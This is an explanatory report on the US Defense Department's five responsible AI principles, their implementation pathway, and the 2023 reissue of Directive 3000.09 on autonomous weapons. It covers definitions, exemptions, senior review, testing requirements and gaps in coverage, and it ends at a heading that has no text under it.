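# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Framework and the 2023 Directive on Autonomous Weapons

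## What are the responsible AI framework and Directive 3000.09, and where did they come from?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has two sets of rules that apply to weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). The first is a framework for "responsible AI", which consists of five ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan for carrying them out. It covers all of DoD's AI, on and off the battlefield. The second is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", a policy dating from 2012. It covers weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person's direction, whether or not they use AI. The framework and the directive originated separately, but DoD wrote the five principles into the directive when it reissued it on 25 January 2023.

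### Five principles for military AI

The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary adopted them on 21 February 2020, under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration kept them, as Doubleday (2021), in *Pentagon No. 2 reaffirms artificial intelligence principles, establishes 'Responsible AI Working Council'*, reported. In plain terms:

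- Responsible: DoD personnel use judgment and care with AI, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use it.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the people who work with an AI system understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI system has well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
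- Governable: DoD designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

None of the five sets a numerical threshold or names an official who must check anything. That work fell to a later memo.

### The Hicks memo and the Responsible AI Working Council

On 26 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). Hicks reaffirmed the principles and applied them to all DoD AI for both warfighting and business uses, "of any scale, including AI-enabled autonomous systems".

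Gregory Allen, a former strategy and policy director at DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, pointed out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that DoD had never formally defined "AI-enabled". He presumed that Hicks meant machine learning in the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Without a definition, it was unclear whether an F-35 fighter would become an AI-enabled weapon if engineers used machine learning to improve one of its sensors. The glossary of the reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still has no entry for the term.

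Hicks organized the work under six "foundational tenets":

1. Governance: set up oversight and accountability across DoD and within each of its components, with incentives to adopt responsible AI.
2. Warfighter trust: train the people who will use AI, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: develop tools and policies that apply responsible AI from the start of a purchase onward, through systems engineering and risk management.
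4. Requirements validation: write responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems, including the ones that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves.
5. Ecosystem: work with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and promote shared international norms.
6. Workforce: recruit, train and keep staff who understand responsible AI.

To carry this out, Hicks created the Responsible AI Working Council. The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then DoD's central AI office, coordinated its work. Members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, six under secretaries' offices, and the offices that handle legal advice, operational testing, cost assessment, inspections, privacy, data and information technology. Several of these offices also help review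 autonomous weapons. The council had no such power, and Hicks described it in her memo as an "initial" body for input and coordination.

Hicks set deadlines for this work. Components had 14 days to name their representatives, who would then be trained in responsible AI. The council had to deliver recommendations on buying AI within 120 days and a plan for developing skilled staff by 1 October 2021. Its main task was to produce a strategy and implementation pathway with practical actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Hicks wanted a first version in 90 days and the final one in 150, which would have been late October 2021.

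### The Responsible AI Pathway

DoD published the final plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after that deadline. By then the council's parent office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was no longer a separate body. A memo of 8 December 2021 had merged it with the Chief Data Officer's staff, the Defense Digital Service and the office behind Advana, DoD's data analytics platform. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) traces this history. The merged office works under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and shares the initials CDAO.

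The Pathway turns the six tenets into specific tasks and assigns each to an office. CDAO coordinates the work and has produced one of the main deliverables, the Responsible AI Toolkit. The toolkit is a process for checking an AI project against the principles and tracking improvements. Its use is voluntary, according to the DoD Inspector General. Another task is to inventory DoD's AI. Diane Staheli, then CDAO's chief of responsible AI, said in CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022) that staff were gathering data for the inventory with GameChanger, a tool on the Advana platform. Her team also had to define performance metrics so that DoD could tell whether the work was having an effect, as well as whether offices had finished their tasks.

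The Pathway also gives DoD's definition of "robust AI", which the 2023 directive adopts by reference. The directive requires the military services to use robust AI in weapons with AI capabilities, so that the weapon is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". An adversarial attack here is an input that an enemy has crafted to make the AI err, and spoofing means feeding it false signals. The system therefore has to keep working under attack and when conditions differ from those on a test range.

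### The council after 2022

The reorganization left the working council among many other groups. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* (2022) reported that the merger brought more than 20 working groups and forums into CDAO. The office's leaders wanted to put them under a single four-star CDAO Governing Council, which replaced a three-star steering group and is a different body from the 2021 working council. Allen welcomed the higher rank but told FedScoop that the Pathway did not specify which issues the new council would decide and which it would only advise on.

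The working council seemed secure for a time. In December 2022 Staheli called it one of the core elements of the Pathway process, and told CDAO's public affairs staff that its governance was now formal and that it would help DoD find "bright spots" and "pain points".

There appears to be no public account after that interview of another meeting, a current list of members or a decision to close the council. Responsible AI work continued at CDAO. The office ran a three-day forum on the subject in October 2024, which it described in *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), and a CDAO (2025) organization chart from February of that year still has a "Responsible AI" unit. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary moved CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*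 (2025). Breaking Defense reported in January 2026 that DoD was dissolving three innovation oversight bodies, and the working council was not among them. The council may have been absorbed into another forum, or it may have stopped meeting.

CDAO's unsettled role may be part of the reason. The office was due to have a charter by June 2022, but two years later the charter was still a draft, and the DoD Inspector General found that CDAO's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department.

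### Directive 3000.09 and its 2023 reissue

The weapons policy is a little over seven years older than the principles. DoD issued it on 21 November 2012, which made the United States the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as Allen noted in the CSIS commentary. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original and later examined the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

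The directive was meant to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that "could lead to unintended engagements", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* (2023). An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The failures can result from software errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, operators' mistakes or unforeseen situations. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also warns that an accident with one of these weapons might start or escalate a conflict. The 2023 directive requires reducing the risk only to "acceptable levels", because the weapon must still do its job.

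DoD reissued the directive largely because it has to update or cancel its directives after ten years. The 2012 text was also out of date, since one of the officials whose approval it required, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, held a post that no longer existed. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old directive required certain weapons to go through a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Horowitz, the DoD official in charge of the revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Lauren Kahn reached much the same view in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

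Horowitz and Scharre both helped shape the policy, so their word alone is not enough, but the directive's definitions support their account. The 2023 text replaces "human operator" with "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The new references to the AI principles and the Pathway are a more substantial change. Another revision may follow, since the White House ordered an update in 2026.

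### Three kinds of weapon

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, listens for radar signals that match a stored library, and flies into the source when it detects a match. Allen, in the CSIS commentary, used the Harpy to show that a weapon with ordinary software can meet the definition, which depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target, regardless of whether the weapon uses machine learning. A missile that uses AI only to steer more efficiently is not autonomous in this sense.

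An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. One use that the 2023 directive describes is defending a crewed ship or a base against a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive at once for people to target them individually. The system selects and fires at the missiles while the operator watches and can stop it.

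A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody guides them after launch, if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

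The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a group, so a weapon ordered to hit any tank of a given type would not be semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is on its way to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one.

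The directive classifies weapons by their intended use as well as their capabilities. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to engage only what the operator selected. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can recognize and track targets by themselves and could plausibly be classed as autonomous weapons. But an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites. The same hardware could move to a different category if the military intended to use it differently.

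### No ban, and no "human in the loop" rule

US policy neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in DoD's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit for lethal attacks on people. Allen quoted both in the CSIS commentary and answered that no such rule appears in the directive or in any other DoD policy. Pelini's mistake mattered in practice because defense against incoming drones is among the uses for which the policy allows the most autonomy. The belief persisted after DoD reissued the directive, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous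 Weapon Systems*, found Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders still citing the supposed requirement.

DoD requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, without approving each shot. Just Security likewise interprets the standard as not requiring constant control, though the people who authorize and operate the weapon must still obey the law of war and the safety rules.

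DoD has not specified what level of judgment is "appropriate". In a 2016 statement, the US Mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

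## Which weapons need senior approval, and what do the reviewers check?

An autonomous weapon system needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits one of four exemptions. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. At a January 2024 event, Horowitz called getting so many top officials to agree a "huge bureaucratic lift," according to the transcript in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024).

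For DoD's largest programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full-scale engineering. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Research and prototyping need no senior approval, as Horowitz stressed in 2025, so a weapon can be well advanced before senior officials have to review it. In early 2023, even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*.

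Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must pass hardware and software testing and a legal review, even if it is exempt from senior approval.

### The four exemptions

In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense exempts:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which DoD intends them to work as autonomous weapons. The force they apply may be lethal or non-lethal, and kinetic (a missile strike, for example) or non-kinetic (such as radio jamming).
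2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel in local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. They may protect a fixed installation with people in it or a platform with people on board, such as a ship. The defense may be networked, so a weapon that protects a base can be somewhere else.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment.
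4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to materiel, under DoD's separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

Materiel means equipment, not people. A supervised gun that picked out attackers on foot at the gate of a base would need senior approval. So would a missile defense system that no operator could stop.

This limit is less clear in practice because equipment often has people in it. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, made that point about tanks to Breaking Defense. He also thought the word "defending" gave weapon builders a lot of room in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no one had sought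 senior approval for the cannon. An operator would still have to be able to stop it.

The reference to networked defense raises the question of whether a weapon could keep firing after losing its link to a distant supervisor. Breaking Defense concluded that it could, which might save lives during a jamming attack or lead to deaths if the system malfunctioned. However, the directive's definitions require that operators be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even when it fails, and its examples of failure include degraded communications. A weapon that kept selecting targets after losing its link would arguably not qualify for the exemption.

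The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) could suggest that some need it, because it describes the review as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". That phrase may be left over from the original policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which had review guidelines for "Certain Autonomous or Semi-Autonomous Weapon Systems".

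Some systems fall outside the directive altogether. These include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers manually.

The military service or agency responsible for a weapon must submit it for review if it needs senior approval, but the directive does not name a single official who decides whether a weapon is exempt. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that DoD's purchasing guidance calls for a written record of each exemption, which program staff should make before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run military operations, need the senior officials' approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

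### When a modified weapon needs a new review

An existing weapon needs both approvals if engineers modify it to select its own targets, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch suggested that this rule could answer an old criticism of armed drones, which had escaped proper review because the military first used them unarmed, for surveillance.

A new version of an approved autonomous weapon needs another full review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the original's that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, if officials had approved a drone for hunting radar vehicles in the desert, adapting it to attack ships would almost certainly require a new review, because both its targets and its environment would change. A small improvement in how it recognized the same radars might not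 require one.

The directive does not specify how much change is "substantial". This could matter a great deal for weapons that use machine learning, because developers may retrain the algorithms often. Even without a new senior review, testers must check that changes have not weakened the weapon's critical safety features.

### Three examples on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the review. It has four yes-or-no questions:

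- Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or does DoD intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that engages materiel to protect crewed platforms or installations from time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that engages materiel to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel?

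If the answer to any question is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, the senior officials review it, and DoD may not develop or field it if they refuse approval.

If an operator picks out an enemy patrol boat on a screen and fires a homing missile that steers itself into the boat, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because a person chose the target. If the manufacturer added a mode in which the missile flew to an area and looked for boats by itself, the missile would need approval, even if crews rarely used that mode.

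A warship's supervised defense against a saturation missile attack is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It is exempt from senior approval because it has a supervisor, shoots only at missiles and protects a ship with a crew. Horowitz gives the Phalanx gun as an example. The Navy has deployed it since 1980 and has used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy wanted such a system to select and shoot at swimmers.

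A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target, would need both approvals if it picked out armored vehicles by itself. An operator who orders it to destroy any armored vehicle in a valley has not selected a "specific target group", so the munition is autonomous. It is used to attack and its force is lethal, so none of the exemptions applies. A video link and an abort button would not exempt it, because supervision exempts a weapon only when it is used for defense.

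### What the officials verify

Before formal development, the officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the way that DoD plans to use the weapon.
2. The weapon will finish an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.
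3. The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
4. The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and cyberattack.
5. Plans exist to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures.
6. If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI Pathway.
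7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the officials need evidence about the finished weapon and the people who will use it. They must verify that:

1. The weapon, its controls, and the training and tactics for it demonstrably allow appropriate human judgment and lawful use.
2. The safety and security measures are in place, and DoD has a way to spot changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures.
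3. Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.
4. Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine on what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and turn its functions on and off.
6. If the weapon uses AI, its deployment and use will be consistent with the principles and the Pathway.
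7. Lawyers have completed the full legal review.

Reviewers check the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets as separate items only before development. Testers must still confirm that every weapon stays within its limits, but the officials who approve fielding have to rely on more general checks, such as the legal review, to assess the risk to non-targets.

Horowitz described the reviews as a "simple checklist" of rules that already existed, and most of the items are requirements that any weapon should meet. Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder, because the directive contains no numerical thresholds. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Human Rights Watch noted that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 one, whose stated aim was to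 "ensure" that weapons were robust. The newer wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgment.

That judgment depends on good tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing and assesses whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. DoD's budget request in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

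### The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group

The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviews. It is separate from the Responsible AI Working Council. The Under Secretary for Policy supervises it, assigns its chair and approves its charter. Its members represent:

- the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews
- DoD's General Counsel
- CDAO
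- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- four offices under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which deal with strategy, communications and cyber, force structure, and legal advice.

Members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which rules out contractors and independent experts. The military services have no seats of their own, although they will often request approval.

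The group gathers information for the senior officials and helps them consider all of DoD's interests before each decision. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Horowitz said the group would "put the paper package together" and suggested that it would not make decisions itself. On request, it also advises the services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies on whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems might come up in a review. An office that is sure its weapon is exempt does not have to ask, so the group may never see some exemptions.

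### What changed from the 2012 procedure

The 2012 policy also required one review before development and another before fielding, but it had no working group or flow chart. The Department of Defense listed three exemptions in 2012 and four in 2023. It added one for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the local defense exemption to networked weapons. Human Rights Watch welcomed one stricter requirement. Before development, reviewers must now check that a weapon will stay within its intended area, while the 2012 policy mentioned only the timeframe.

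In 2018, DoD replaced the post of acquisition under secretary with two new offices. The head of each office now takes part in one of the approvals.

### The public record of reviews

DoD appears not to have used the senior review in its first decade. In March 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service found the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through the process, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of DoD had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

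The United States was already using Phalanx, an autonomous weapon that is exempt from the review. Other projects were still experimental. Breaking Defense raised the possibility that DoD had waived the review for some weapons. Some DoD staff also mistakenly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, which may have discouraged proposals.

DoD became less open after it reissued the directive. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new text took effect, an official told advocacy groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer, and in September a spokesperson declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In August, however, a senior DoD expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop, "we have started that," referring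 to the review process, and suggested the details were classified. This is the best public evidence that DoD has used the review, but it comes from one unnamed official, and "started" could mean anything from a first meeting to an approval.

Little has become public since. Horowitz did not name a reviewed weapon at the January 2024 event. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported that DoD was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, inside an autonomous weapon. Just Security noted in July 2026 that there were no reports of DoD authorizing offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that DoD had not directly denied deploying them.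 Congress is due to receive annual reports on approvals, but there appears to be no public count of reviews, approvals or refusals.

### Easier approval and the dispute over secrecy

Several experts thought the 2023 revision would help weapon builders. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that it seemed meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would know which criteria to meet. Scharre said that DoD was "putting in place the mechanics" to carry out the reviews. Horowitz argued in 2025 that the requirements placed no undue burden on the services, and that mistaken beliefs about the rules were holding autonomous weapons back.

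Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Human Rights Watch called for transparent reviews, which it said would build trust and help others monitor the policy and hold DoD accountable. Citing Klare, it also asked DoD to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review.

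Klare's comments show that the two views are compatible. A clear procedure can help a program manager even if nobody outside DoD can check how officials apply it. DoD has good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew how a weapon selected its targets could build better decoys, but this doesn't explain why it won't say how many weapons it has reviewed. It disclosed the number in 2019, when it was zero, and gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for withholding it later.

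Without records, outsiders have to rely on official statements, which are sometimes wrong. In June 2026, a DoD official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop.

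## What do the AI principles add, and how far do they reach into lethal autonomy?

The principles add a few requirements to the rules for autonomous weapons, mainly about bias and shutting down AI that goes wrong. Other parts of the 2023 directive already cover most of what the principles require. The principles don't forbid any kind of weapon or target, and they apply only to weapons that use AI, which some autonomous weapons don't.

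### Where the directive cites the principles

In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense cites the principles, the Responsible AI Pathway or both in these places:

- General policy (paragraphs 1.2.b and 1.2.f): the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" both documents.
- Requirements (2.3.d, 2.8.b and 2.8.c): CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing both. CDAO must also issue guidance on how AI systems can demonstrate that they follow them.
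- Design (2.9.b(4)): the military services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies must use "robust AI", as the Pathway defines it.
- Use (2.12.b): combatant commanders must employ AI in these weapons consistently with both documents.
- Review before formal development (4.1.c(6)): senior officials must verify that plans are in place to ensure consistency with both.
- Review before fielding (4.1.d(6)): senior officials must verify that the deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent" with both.

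The Responsible AI Working Council appears only in the list of references, as the author of the Pathway.

Before development, the officials check only for plans, which is reasonable because there may be no finished AI to test. Before fielding, surprisingly, they still verify only that future use "will be consistent" with the principles. Other items on the same list require results. For example, tests must "have demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and safety measures must "have been implemented".

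Some of this has an innocent explanation. Use comes after fielding, and an official told Human Rights Watch and other groups in January 2023 that DoD's style guide calls for "will" instead of "shall". The officials reviewing a weapon could still pass it based on a credible promise, because the check does not require a test result.

Consistency with the Pathway is even harder to judge. The Pathway has more than 60 lines of effort, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), and many are tasks for DoD offices, such as training staff. It is not obvious how a weapon could be consistent or inconsistent with such tasks.

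### The testable requirements

The "concrete, testable requirements" were supposed to make these checks more precise. More than three years after DoD reissued the directive, neither office appears to have published them, though they may exist in internal or classified documents.

When DoD adopted the AI principles, officials said the department would not field AI that failed to meet them, but admitted that they had yet to define responsible AI, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022) that the principles were "not sufficient" without standard terms. It suggested borrowing some from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as "safe" in place of "governable".

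The closest published substitute is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by a third office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The manual requires the test strategy for an AI-enabled system to "document and demonstrate alignment" with the five principles in the context of the system's mission. Testers must also evaluate all five when they judge whether the system is effective and suitable. These requirements are stronger than the directive's fielding check because they call for a demonstration.

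For specifics, however, the manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which is voluntary. The toolkit's risk guide, the Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, also describes itself as voluntary. The department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains that the toolkit's assessment process, SHIELD, produces "Statements of Concern", short factual statements about risks. Project staff use them as a starting point for reducing those risks. The resulting list of problems is useful, but it is not a standard that a weapon can pass or fail.

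The manual is more concrete about ordinary testing. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must try to deceive the AI and corrupt its data. The manual does not set a minimum score, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that relied on either would still have to follow the principles, but testers would have no procedure in this manual for checking whether it did.

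The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who shares responsibility for the missing requirements, has also published guidance, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It has a section on ethics, but its summary of Directive 3000.09 leaves out the AI principles.

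DoD may have had a reason not to write one list of requirements for every system. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) describes responsible AI as turning principles into metrics and benchmarks that "fit the use case at hand". A payroll program and a missile should not have to meet the same accuracy threshold. But DoD could still publish requirements for one class of weapon. CDAO's web page *Responsible AI* states that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the principles, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what counts as aligned.

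### Applying the principles to a loitering munition

A loitering munition that picks out armored vehicles by itself needs senior approval, whether or not it uses AI. If it recognizes the vehicles with machine-learning software, the AI principles apply too.

| Principle | What it could demand of the munition | What other clauses already require |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Identifiable people decide where and when to launch it, and answer for the results. | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, obey the law of war and train on the weapon. |
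| Equitable | Developers look for vehicles, terrain or weather that cause the software to make more mistakes, and reduce the errors. | The design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. No other clause mentions bias. |
| Traceable | Developers document the training images, the labels and their design choices. | Relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and its data sources. |
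| Reliable | DoD defines the munition's use, such as attacking armored vehicles in open desert, and tests it for that use throughout its life. | Testers use realistic conditions and test again after changes. The weapon stays within limits on time and area. |
| Governable | The munition or its operator can detect unintended behavior and stop it. | The weapon ends an attack that it cannot complete within its limits, or asks the operator for input. Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off. |

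The "equitable" principle probably adds the most. Bias in a weapon can mean systematic errors in recognizing targets. The autonomous systems guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, because its software never properly learned to recognize stop signs. If few of the munition's training images showed farm machinery, it might mistake a tractor for an armored vehicle. Realistic tests could reveal the problem, but this principle gives developers a specific reason to look for it.

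Traceability adds less because the directive already requires relevant staff to be able to explain the weapon's technology, while the principle requires only an "appropriate understanding" of it. Both requirements may be hard to meet. According to the guidebook, directly evaluating a machine-learning algorithm can be impossible because the patterns it uses depend on its training data as well as its code. Good records of that data may be the most that reviewers can get.

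The "governable" principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and its effect depends on how officials interpret it. If it applies to each munition in flight, the munition needs either a radio link that survives jamming or a way to detect its own mistakes. If it applies to the whole fleet, DoD could comply by withdrawing the software after a bad strike. The stricter reading could come close to requiring supervision of every AI weapon. But the fleet-wide reading fits the rest of the directive better, because officials can approve autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

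None of the five principles addresses whether it is acceptable for a weapon to choose whom or what to attack. A munition that reliably hit the right vehicles, with good records and a working off switch, could satisfy them all.

### What the principles leave out

The clearest gap in the AI principles' coverage is autonomous weapons that don't use AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* quotes an official as saying that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities" (Garamone, 2023). The Harpy, which matches radar signals against a stored library, is a plausible example. Officials reviewing such a weapon would not check it against the AI principles.

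The size of the gap depends on how "AI" is defined. The testing manual defines an AI-enabled system as one that operates "in whole or in part, using AI". For testing purposes, this fills the gap in DoD's definitions that Allen pointed out in 2022, and an F-35 with a machine-learning sensor would count as AI-enabled. The manual also defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That might include even the Harpy's signal matching. The autonomous systems guidebook treats some rule-based software as AI but excludes automatic systems "without complex rules". A program office could therefore argue either way about whether an older design counts as AI.

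Unlike senior review, the principles also cover AI in semi-autonomous weapons. If a pilot selects a ship and fires a missile with an AI seeker at it, the missile is exempt from senior approval, but its AI must still be robust and consistent with the principles. Testers and the service's own staff check this, instead of three of DoD's top officials.

The directive generally does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms, or software that only recommends targets to a person. Such recommendation software therefore does not need the directive's reviews, even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests. The AI principles still apply to it, because the 2021 memo covers all of DoD's AI. A DoD article about a 2023 international declaration also counted decision support systems as military AI.

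The directive binds only DoD. Human Rights Watch noted that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or law enforcement and border agencies. The directive also allows autonomous weapons to be sold abroad under existing export procedures. Human Rights Watch objected that the United States would lose exclusive control over weapons once they left the country.

### What counts as "appropriate" human judgment

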